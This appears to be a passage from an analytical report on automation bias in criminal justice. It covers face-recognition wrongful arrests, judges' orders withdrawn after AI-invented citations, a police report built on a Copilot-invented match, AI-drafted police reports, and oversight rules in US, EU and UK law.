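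On November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer*. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued for damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith saw "good reason" to think no judge would have issued a warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

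The ruling is preliminary. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove them. Other courts also do not have to follow a single district judge's decision. The harder question is what counts as corroboration. If a photo array counts, the ruling protects people in Osorio's position but not those in Dillon's.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a false face match and after a witness picked her from a photo array. She spent ten hours in jail. In December 2024, the ACLU (2024) filed a brief in her lawsuit, arguing that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive, meaning the procedure itself steers the witness towards the suspect. The judge dismissed the suit on August 5, 2025. Ed White (2025) reported for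 the AP, in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, that Detroit had by then changed how it uses the technology, partly because of her arrest.

In an Ohio murder case, the dispute is over a search warrant, and the face match may well have been correct. Cleveland police had footage of the person who shot Blake Story, and later saw a man on street cameras who they thought looked like the shooter. They got a picture of his face from a convenience store, and Clearview AI's software matched it to Qeyeon Tolbert. A detective testified that the man in the store had the same "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics" as the shooter, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*.

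In the case against Tolbert, software connected his name to the face in the store, but only the officers' impression connected the man in the store to the shooting. Even a perfect match would have shown only that Tolbert had been in the store. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* also accuses the detective of concealing the use of face recognition, which would have kept the judge who issued the warrant from questioning the match.

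In January 2025, Judge Richard McMonagle excluded the evidence found in the search. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause alone. Prosecutors appealed, and the case was still before the appeals court in April 2026, when the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) filed a brief under a new appeal number. If the ruling stands, the prosecution of a possible murderer may fail because of a weak warrant. The police could perhaps have avoided that harm by gathering more evidence before they applied for the warrant.

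The Reno case is unusual because the officer who arrested Killinger, named Jager, took full responsibility in a deposition on January 22, 2026. According to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened, that a face match requires corroboration and that there was none. The testimony suggests that telling officers a match needs corroboration may not be enough to prevent such arrests. But Jager testified after being sued, and may have understood the requirement better by then than on the day of the arrest.

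### The case for using face searches

Police value the technology because it can give them a name when they have only a picture. O'Connell was looking for a man who had approached a child, and neither booking photographs nor the sex offender registry had produced a suspect. In Cleveland, software matched a face from a shop camera to a name. In its policy, the Kentucky League of Cities describes the technology as improving investigations and public safety. According to The Marshall Project, Milwaukee's police department considered giving private companies 2.5 million jail booking photos in return for search licenses worth $24,000, and officials promised not to use the results to establish probable cause.

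Defenders can add that older methods also lead police to accuse innocent people. Witnesses misremember faces and informants lie, yet police do not ignore either. They are supposed to check what they hear, and could do the same with a match. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office took this position after Dillon sued, stating that results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause based on one.

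This argument supports running searches if somebody then does the checking, but it is a poor defence of current practice because the Post found departments in 12 states that had skipped that step. Police also can't easily show how large the benefit is. Without knowing how many searches lead to the right person, they can't weigh solved crimes against wrongful arrests, and critics can't calculate an error rate.

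### Automation bias or poor police work

The ACLU blames automation bias for Dillon's arrest, but it also describes "a cascade of investigative failures". That is a different explanation, because an officer who never checks alibis will arrest innocent people whether their names come from software or a neighbour.

There is plenty of evidence of poor investigation. The Post concluded that basic work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos, could probably have ruled out most of the eight people then known to have been wrongly arrested. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a Jacksonville case in which the justice system failed an innocent person at nearly every step. Haste is a less convincing explanation, at least for Dillon's arrest, because O'Connell had almost nine months between the incident and the warrant request, and nobody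 worked on the case for most of that time.

Yet the officers' language suggests that the software carried special weight. One police report that the Post found called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". O'Connell put "93% match" in his affidavit and, by Dillon's account, told a man who was denying everything that he was convinced. O'Connell had the contrary evidence and had requested some of it himself. The documents are consistent with two explanations for leaving it out. He may have trusted the match, which would be the strong form of automation bias, or he may have wanted to get a weak case past a judge, which would be closer to dishonesty and is what the ACLU's charge of "deliberate omission" implies.

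The judge's case differs because the affidavit contained hardly any contrary evidence to overlook. The judge relied on an officer's sworn word, as judges do with every warrant. A warning about face recognition might have led the judge to ask about the picture or the other candidates, but it would not have revealed the plate search or the phone call.

Separating the two explanations would require comparing how thoroughly officers check names from face searches and names from human tips. If they check both equally badly, the software is not the cause of their carelessness. Lawsuits can't provide that comparison, because they arise only when an arrest goes wrong. A detective who dropped a match after noticing that the candidate lived 300 miles away would not appear in the court records.

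The two causes probably work together. O'Connell's investigation was already thin before December 15, 2023. He had not obtained the order records or looked for older footage of a man described as a regular. This put no innocent person at risk until the match gave him a suspect. The array then made his incomplete investigation look finished.

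## Generative AI in courts and police forces

A risk score or a face search does one job, so researchers can test it on that job before officials rely on it. Courts and police forces mostly began using language models, software that learns from large amounts of text to produce plausible wording in reply to a request, before such testing. General-purpose products built on these models, like ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, will attempt many kinds of task, including legal opinions and intelligence briefings. Staff can start using them at work before anyone in charge has tested them or even decided to adopt them.

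### Checking text instead of a score

Validation requires a defined task with known answers. A model that rarely errs when summarising contracts may still err often when recalling football fixtures, and its error rate can change when a user rewords the request or the vendor updates the product. Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, warns that vendors market AI systems directly to practitioners, most of whom lack the time and expertise to evaluate them. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in the RAND report *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, conclude that adoption seems to have outpaced shared standards for evaluation.

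The output of generative AI is also harder to assess than a score. A page of fluent prose may contain dozens of claims, and an invented one (often called a hallucination) reads like the others. A judge who sees "4 out of 6" on a printout knows that a tool produced it, but once someone pastes a generated page into a longer document, later readers may not know that software wrote it.

Checking a model's output can take nearly as long as doing the work without it. A law clerk can verify a quotation by finding it in the decision, but has to read the decision to verify a summary of what it held. Finding a relevant case that the model left out means doing the research again. The clerk will therefore be tempted to check only a sample.

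Suppose a judicial opinion contains 60 statements that a clerk could check, and each has the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Chance that a statement is wrong | Chance of at least one error in the opinion | Statements checked per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 20 |
| 1% | 45% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1,000 |

Models have improved greatly since 2025, so the mistakes described below are a poor guide to how often current models invent things. But a lower error rate makes checking more tedious. In the bottom row, a clerk who checked every statement would find about one error every 17 opinions. A clerk who checked only ten statements per opinion would miss a lone error five times out of six.

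### Two withdrawn court orders

On July 23, 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders in civil cases after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing, in a challenge to a state law.

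Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the reported errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that they were not alleged to have made, and attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them. It also said that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. That error bore directly on the question before Neals, because the CorMedix defendants wanted him to dismiss the suit.

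Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law, according to a second letter from Grassley (2025). It also cited declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the case. Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them. Yet a magistrate judge in the same court had ordered a lawyer in another case to explain, under oath, a brief that cited nonexistent authorities.

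In October, Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) both acknowledged that their staff had used AI.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
| Purpose | Legal research | Drafting from public documents in the case |
| Time from issue to withdrawal | 23 days | 3 days |
| Review skipped | Several levels, including citation checks | Several levels, including citation checks |
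| Main change afterwards | Written ban on generative AI for research and drafting | Review by a second clerk, with every cited case printed and attached |

Both judges attributed the errors to the release of an early draft that had not gone through their normal review. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open whether the review would have caught the errors. Grassley had asked both judges to describe the human review before release, and neither stated whether he had read the draft himself.

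The new safeguards would catch some of the errors better than others. Printing every cited case would expose an invented decision, and might expose an invented quotation if somebody checked for it. But the known errors in Wingate's order concerned the parties, the statute and the declarations, so review by a second clerk is the more useful change there. Neals had already banned generative AI verbally, and the intern broke that rule as well as the law school's. Putting the ban in writing makes ignorance a weaker excuse, but a clerk reviewing a draft still has to notice when somebody has broken it. The ban's scope is also unclear, because both judges' chambers use citation-checking software that contains AI, and clerks are supposed to verify its results too.

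Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought Neals had drawn the wrong lesson and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. A ban gives up any benefit staff could get from using it carefully. It may also encourage them to hide their use, which would make the resulting text harder to check.

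Nobody can estimate from these two orders how often AI introduces errors into rulings. Opposing lawyers found the mistakes because their clients had a strong interest in close reading, and because a misquoted client or an unknown plaintiff is easy to notice. A subtly wrong summary of a precedent might go unnoticed. There is also no comparison with documents drafted without AI. Legal documents contained mistakes long before chatbots, and Grassley's letter to Neals has at least two. A footnote names Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case, and Grassley complains that the replacement opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one, although Neals had acknowledged the withdrawn opinion in a footnote.

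### The football match that never took place

In November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any visiting supporters. The city's safety advisory group, which advises on public events, had recommended giving Maccabi's supporters no tickets. West Midlands Police had told the group that it preferred this option, relying partly on disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

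In a written report for the safety advisory group's meeting on October 24, the police force stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023. No such match took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, sent these preliminary findings to the Home Secretary in January.

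The invented match did not cause the original decision. The group first advised the ban on October 16, after a spoken briefing that did not mention the match. The written report came eight days later, when public criticism had led to another meeting, which the group's chair wanted to use for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The report could still have changed the outcome, but the group already had a position to defend.

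A public fixture list would have exposed the mistake in minutes, so checking the claim would have taken less effort than the work itself. The force had staff whose job was to validate intelligence, but the senior officer who prepared the report did not involve the commander responsible for intelligence, and some of the report's contents never passed through the force's intelligence unit. The most senior level of the force then approved the report. Failing to consult evidence that is easy to find is the weak form of automation bias, at least for whoever ran the search. The officers who approved the report may not have known that the claim came from a machine.

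Cooke found eight inaccuracies in the report and attributed only the invented match to AI. Four of them show the range.

| What the force wrote | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi had played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match |
| 5,000 officers policed the disorder in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
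| Several Dutch officers were injured | One suffered hearing loss |

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's advice. This explains the exaggerations about Amsterdam well, because they made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous. It explains the West Ham claim less well, because the sentence Cooke quotes mentions no trouble at the match, although some press accounts say Copilot invented crowd disorder. A general failure to check sources explains both kinds of error, and banning Copilot would have removed only one of the eight errors.

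The force also struggled to establish where the claim had come from. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and members of parliament that nobody had used AI. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) recounts that he blamed a Google search before writing to MPs on January 14 to admit that Copilot was the source. He retired that month. Spain's VioGén system records whether police accept its ratings, so an auditor can count how often they do. Nobody could make a similar count in Birmingham because the Copilot output had become an ordinary sentence in a police report.

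In February, a parliamentary committee found that West Midlands Police had been "overly reliant on inaccurate and unverified information" (McCaffrey, 2026). By August, the police watchdog was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, while Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report (IOPC, 2026). None of the allegations is yet proven, but the watchdog has not treated the person who ran the searches as solely responsible.

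The inspectorate's final report followed in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI, and that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

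Other British forces have had problems with AI in evidence. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that Derbyshire police removed an officer from frontline duties in June 2026, during a criminal investigation into the alleged use of AI to create evidential material in several cases. A week earlier, the head of the national policing body for AI had said that several forces had been told to stop using it to draft court statements because of doubts about its reliability. According to the same article, he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed as a result. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported another investigation into whether a senior Derbyshire detective had used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases.

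### Police reports drafted from body camera audio

Some American police forces openly use a language model in a purpose-built product. Draft One, which the body camera manufacturer Axon launched in 2024, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a model from OpenAI to turn the transcript into a draft police report. The officer must fill in or delete bracketed gaps in the draft, and then edits the text and signs off that it is accurate.

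An officer is in some ways better placed than a judge's clerk to check an AI draft, because the officer was at the scene. But the draft is generated from audio, so the officer has to remember to add silent actions, such as a suspect reaching for a pocket. The ACLU has objected that reading the AI's draft first may alter the officer's own memory. That would be a form of anchoring, and the officer's signature would not reveal it, because the officer would sincerely believe the report.

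Comparing the draft with the signed report would show what the officer changed. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft, and that an Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Without the draft, a defence lawyer who finds a false sentence in a report cannot tell whether the officer wrote it or missed it in the draft, and a police chief cannot find out how many officers sign drafts almost unchanged.

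Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah requires a report written with generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and its author to certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524 also requires disclosure and a signature. Under the California law, the agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and record who used the AI and which footage the draft came from. Disclosure warns readers to be careful, but keeping the first draft would also let a court or a researcher see what, if anything, the officer changed.

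### Trials of speed and quality

The main argument for such products is that they free officers from paperwork. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Man's Hand*, a randomised trial in the patrol division of a medium-sized US police department, with 85 officers and 755 reports. AI assistance did not significantly change how long officers spent writing. A comparison covering 6,084 reports over a year gave the same result. Officers may have typed less but spent the saved time reading and correcting, though the trial did not establish this. It also did not test whether the reports became more accurate. Newer models might improve both speed and accuracy.

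Results for legal work are more favourable. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They randomly assigned students to do each task unaided, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up real sources and supplies them to a model. Both tools improved the quality of the work and significantly raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

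Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also invented some material. Those using Vincent AI invented material about as often as students working without AI, which suggests that connecting a model to real sources can remove much of the extra risk of invention. The models in the study date from 2024, so current systems probably invent material less often. It is less clear how far the gains carry over to judges, who have to reach a decision as well as produce a document. A persuasive draft may settle a judge's mind before the judge has weighed the arguments.

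### Court rules on judges' use of AI

The US federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. Conrad (2025), the director of the courts' Administrative Office, described it to Grassley. The guidance advises judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and urges extreme caution in using it for novel legal questions. It recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces, and reminds them that they are accountable for the result. It also encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

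The guidance consists of suggestions and leaves much to each judge. Under it, users need only consider whether to disclose their use of AI, whereas Warren and colleagues recommend that courts disclose it in their findings whenever it informs a judicial outcome. A litigant who does not know that a model helped write an order has less reason to check the order's quotations. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's separate efforts to write formal rules for AI have met difficulties over the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI, and that officials are close to shelving them.

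In England and Wales, guidance last updated in October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It accepts the use of AI for summarising long texts but advises against using it for legal research that judges cannot verify independently. A year later, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* set out a "cautious but positive" approach. The judiciary will adopt AI to support judicial decisions but not replace them, with strict safeguards and "robust testing".

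Testing would restore the usual practice of validating tools before use, at least for tools that the courts choose themselves. It would not cover an intern's use of a chatbot in a browser, or show how well a hurried clerk checks a draft. A court could measure how well its staff check drafts by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many they find.

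## What the law asks of the person who decides

Lawmakers and judges have written many rules about automated tools and some about the people who use them. The rules about people mostly cover who decides, what training or warnings they receive and what reasons they must give, and few cover how accurately they decide. For example, neither American nor European law requires a court to plant errors in practice drafts and count how many its staff catch.

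### A risk score at sentencing

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report, which gives the judge background on a defendant, included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when ruling out probation. The sentence was six years in prison and five of supervision.

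He argued that the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, for three reasons. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so he could not check its accuracy. The score described a group of similar offenders, but he had a right to an individual sentence. It also took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record that accompanied the score, and could argue that the score was wrong. It also reasoned that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that sentencing could still be individual because judges could disagree with a score that did not fit the defendant. The court cited guidance from the state's corrections department, which expected staff to disagree with such assessments in about 10% of cases. This figure offers little reassurance because an override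 rate does not show whether the overrides are right.

The court did limit how judges may use the score. It may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may it be the determining factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Finally, any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry five warnings:

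- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
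- The developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

All five warnings are about the tool. None tells judges that they may give a score too much weight without noticing.

### How much weight to give a score

The *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) argues that the warnings are unlikely to make judges suitably sceptical, because they do not indicate how far to discount a score. "Some studies have raised questions" could refer to a trivial flaw or a serious one. The warnings leave out, for example, the size of the racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rate. Without such details, a judge might ignore the warnings, or discount the scores so heavily that low-risk defendants lose the benefit of a low score.

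Suppose a judge takes "high risk" to mean a 60% chance of reoffending. The five warnings give the judge a reason to doubt that figure but no basis for choosing 50% or 30% instead. A study of how many people with the same score had reoffended in Wisconsin would provide that basis, but the state had not done one.

The comment proposes excluding tools whose methods are secret, or restricting their use until more studies exist. That would keep some bad tools out of court, but a judge could still defer to a well-tested tool in a case where it is wrong.

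Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain on the record a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. Her own court had found this difficult. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about it. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A trial judge with a full caseload is likely to need more help than the justices did.

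Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is hard to apply in a single case, because nobody can observe what a judge who has seen a score would have decided without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's assurance that Loomis's sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. That assurance is weak evidence, because the judge was defending a sentence already imposed, and an anchor such as a risk score can influence people without their knowledge.

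The requirement to give independent reasons has a similar weakness. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. A judge who cites a defendant's record and then cites the score as support partly counts the same facts twice, even though the written reasons appear to meet the court's test.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for the providers and deployers of AI systems. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a company sells a face search system to a police force, the company is the provider and the force is the deployer. The main duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

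| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider | Make the system appropriately accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system and keep its logs |
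| 27 | Deployers that are public bodies, and some others | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and describe how people will oversee the system |

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The paper argues that the duty should fall on the deployer instead of the provider, or at least on both. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, so it could put a warning beside every score. But the deployer controls workload, such as how many cases a magistrate hears in an afternoon, as well as training, working conditions and whether staff have to answer for their decisions, all of which can affect automation bias.

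Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read it together with Article 14 and require deployers to address the causes they control. That reading is plausible, but a police force could dispute it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some providers to treat adding a notice as enough to meet the duty. Others may encourage users to doubt the output, because the harm from a wrong override falls mainly on the deployer and the person concerned. This could do harm in places like the mid-Atlantic city, where most bail judges already made decisions worse when they overrode the tool. They suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as machines do not make the decisions.

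The Act has stricter rules for identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14, two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. Article 26 bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded images. A second reviewer may catch a careless mistake, but two people who compare the same lookalikes can make the same error. The word "solely" leaves open what further evidence is enough, the question that *Osorio v. Kilmer* raised in Kentucky.

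### Which justice tools are high-risk, and from when

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. In policing they include assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during an investigation. The list also includes identifying people remotely from their faces, and systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Act bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

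The list covers the purpose of VioGén, Spain's domestic violence system, but the Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the scoring system of the German credit agency SCHUFA meets it. Version 4.0 of VioGén, which added up fixed weights, might fall outside the definition for similar reasons, as might a points-based bail tool. Officials can defer to a simple sum as easily as to a complex model, so it would be odd for the Act to cover only the complex model.

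General chatbots are also hard to classify because a system's category depends on its intended purpose. A product sold to judges for legal research is clearly on the list. An intern's private use of a general chatbot is much harder to classify, though a court that adopted one for legal research could take on the provider's duties.

Providers can also exempt some listed systems by declaring that, in their own assessment, the systems pose no significant risk. One ground for exemption is that a system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a tool decisive even if its provider meant it only to support a human decision. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted, so the exemption matters more for tools that check or organise documents than for risk scores.

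None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in this list, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period unless their design changes significantly. The Act's original text ended that period in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

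The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 sets a stronger requirement, that people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training, but it will not apply until December 2027.

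### No express duty to measure joint performance

Even when the high-risk duties apply, no article will expressly require anyone to measure how accurate people's decisions are when they use a tool. The provider of the hypothetical tool that errs in 210 of 1,000 cases would state an accuracy of 79%. Two police forces could buy the tool, train their officers, give them authority to override it and keep the logs. If one force's officers made 268 errors and the other's made 110, both forces could still have met the duties in the table.

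Article 27 requires the rights assessment to describe the planned oversight, but does not require anyone to test whether that oversight works. Providers must monitor their systems after selling them, but they may never learn what a judge finally decided or how the defendant behaved.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the word "effectively" in Article 14 could be a basis for such a test. They argue that oversight cannot be effective if nobody checks whether people have become aware of automation bias. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment might be the best approach, in their view, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

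Enforcement would be difficult too. A regulator can seldom prove automation bias from one bad decision, because an official may err for many reasons. Experts could look for patterns in the records, such as time stamps showing that officers approved long files within seconds, but they would also need to know the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a judicial ruling has no correct answer outside the legal process. This is a serious obstacle for sentencing. It is a weaker one for face matches and quotations, where regulators can check the answers, so they could begin there.

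### When a decision counts as automated

European data protection law instead restricts decisions that no person really makes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards.

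A separate directive, not the GDPR, covers police and criminal courts when they handle data for criminal justice purposes. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions. That law must at least let the person obtain human intervention.

An obvious way to try to avoid both rules is to have an official approve each output. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that many discrimination risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. Officials may lack the time or skill to do more than "rubber stamp" a recommendation, or may follow it to reduce their own responsibility.

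In December 2023, the EU's highest court limited this way of avoiding the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which refused the applicant a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. An official's formal power to decide otherwise is therefore not enough to take a decision outside those rules. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

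Courts may apply the same reasoning to Article 11 of the police directive, which the ruling did not concern but which has similar wording. A woman in Spain whom VioGén had rated at low risk might then argue that the software had decided how much protection she received, and cite the 95% acceptance rate. The ministry could reply that the figure is old and that officers supply the answers behind the rating.

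A test based on how often officials follow a score also has a perverse effect, because even random overrides would help an agency pass it. *SCHUFA* can expose a human step that exists only on paper, but it doesn't guarantee that a real one improves anything.

The United Kingdom amended its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under that Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act contains parallel provisions for the police.

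The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined and lets ministers specify in regulations what counts. It also permits most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards, whereas the earlier law prohibited them with exceptions. The person concerned can contest such a decision and obtain human intervention. But the official who reconsiders the case may see the original output and can give it too much weight, as an official making the original decision might have.

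### Excessive deference in English judicial review

English law has older principles that could apply whether or not a decision counts as automated. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body reached its decision lawfully, not whether it was the best one. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify several grounds on which a court could find excessive deference to a tool's output unlawful, though no court had yet used them this way.

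One ground for challenging a decision is that the official failed to take account of a relevant consideration. If an officer refused protection because of a low score and ignored a death threat in the file, the victim could rely on that omission without having to prove automation bias. An official who used a score for a purpose it wasn't designed for might make the opposite mistake and rely on an irrelevant consideration.

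The law also forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means giving up a power to judge each case on its merits. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The minister had refused permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let another minister decide. An official who follows every output without thought arguably lets the software decide in the same way.

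Public bodies must also take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. An official who relies too heavily on a score and fails to look for facts that the tool did not cover could breach this duty of inquiry. The West Midlands force's failure to check the invented football match might be such a breach.

Kazim and Tomlinson expect claims to be much harder where the only evidence is a pattern of decisions. Suppose officials refuse every applicant whom a system flags as high-risk. A court would need detailed data on past decisions to tell whether the officials had stopped thinking for themselves, and public bodies may not collect or publish it. A successful claimant may also gain little, since the court usually sends the case back and the official can reach the same result with better reasons.

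The Court of Appeal has shown some scepticism about human review as a safeguard. In *Bridges* (2020), it ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether their live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also make mistakes, particularly in identification. But they were applying a duty to consider equality, and did not set a standard for how well the officer had to check.

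### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen tested how lay people use risk scores, thinks that most rules on human oversight wrongly assume people can do the oversight asked of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised officials' discretion to override, and others required meaningful human involvement, but all made this assumption. The research suggested to him that people follow wrong advice, reject good advice, struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy and may introduce biases of their own.

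If that is right, an oversight rule can do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed or controversial tool on the ground that an official will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the vendor can blame the official, who had little chance of noticing it. *Loomis* is a good example, because the Wisconsin court approved a secret formula that it did not understand, partly on the ground that judges were free to disagree with the result.

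Green proposes to put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the justification. This would fill the gap in the AI Act, because an agency could no longer rely on officials to correct errors without showing that they do.

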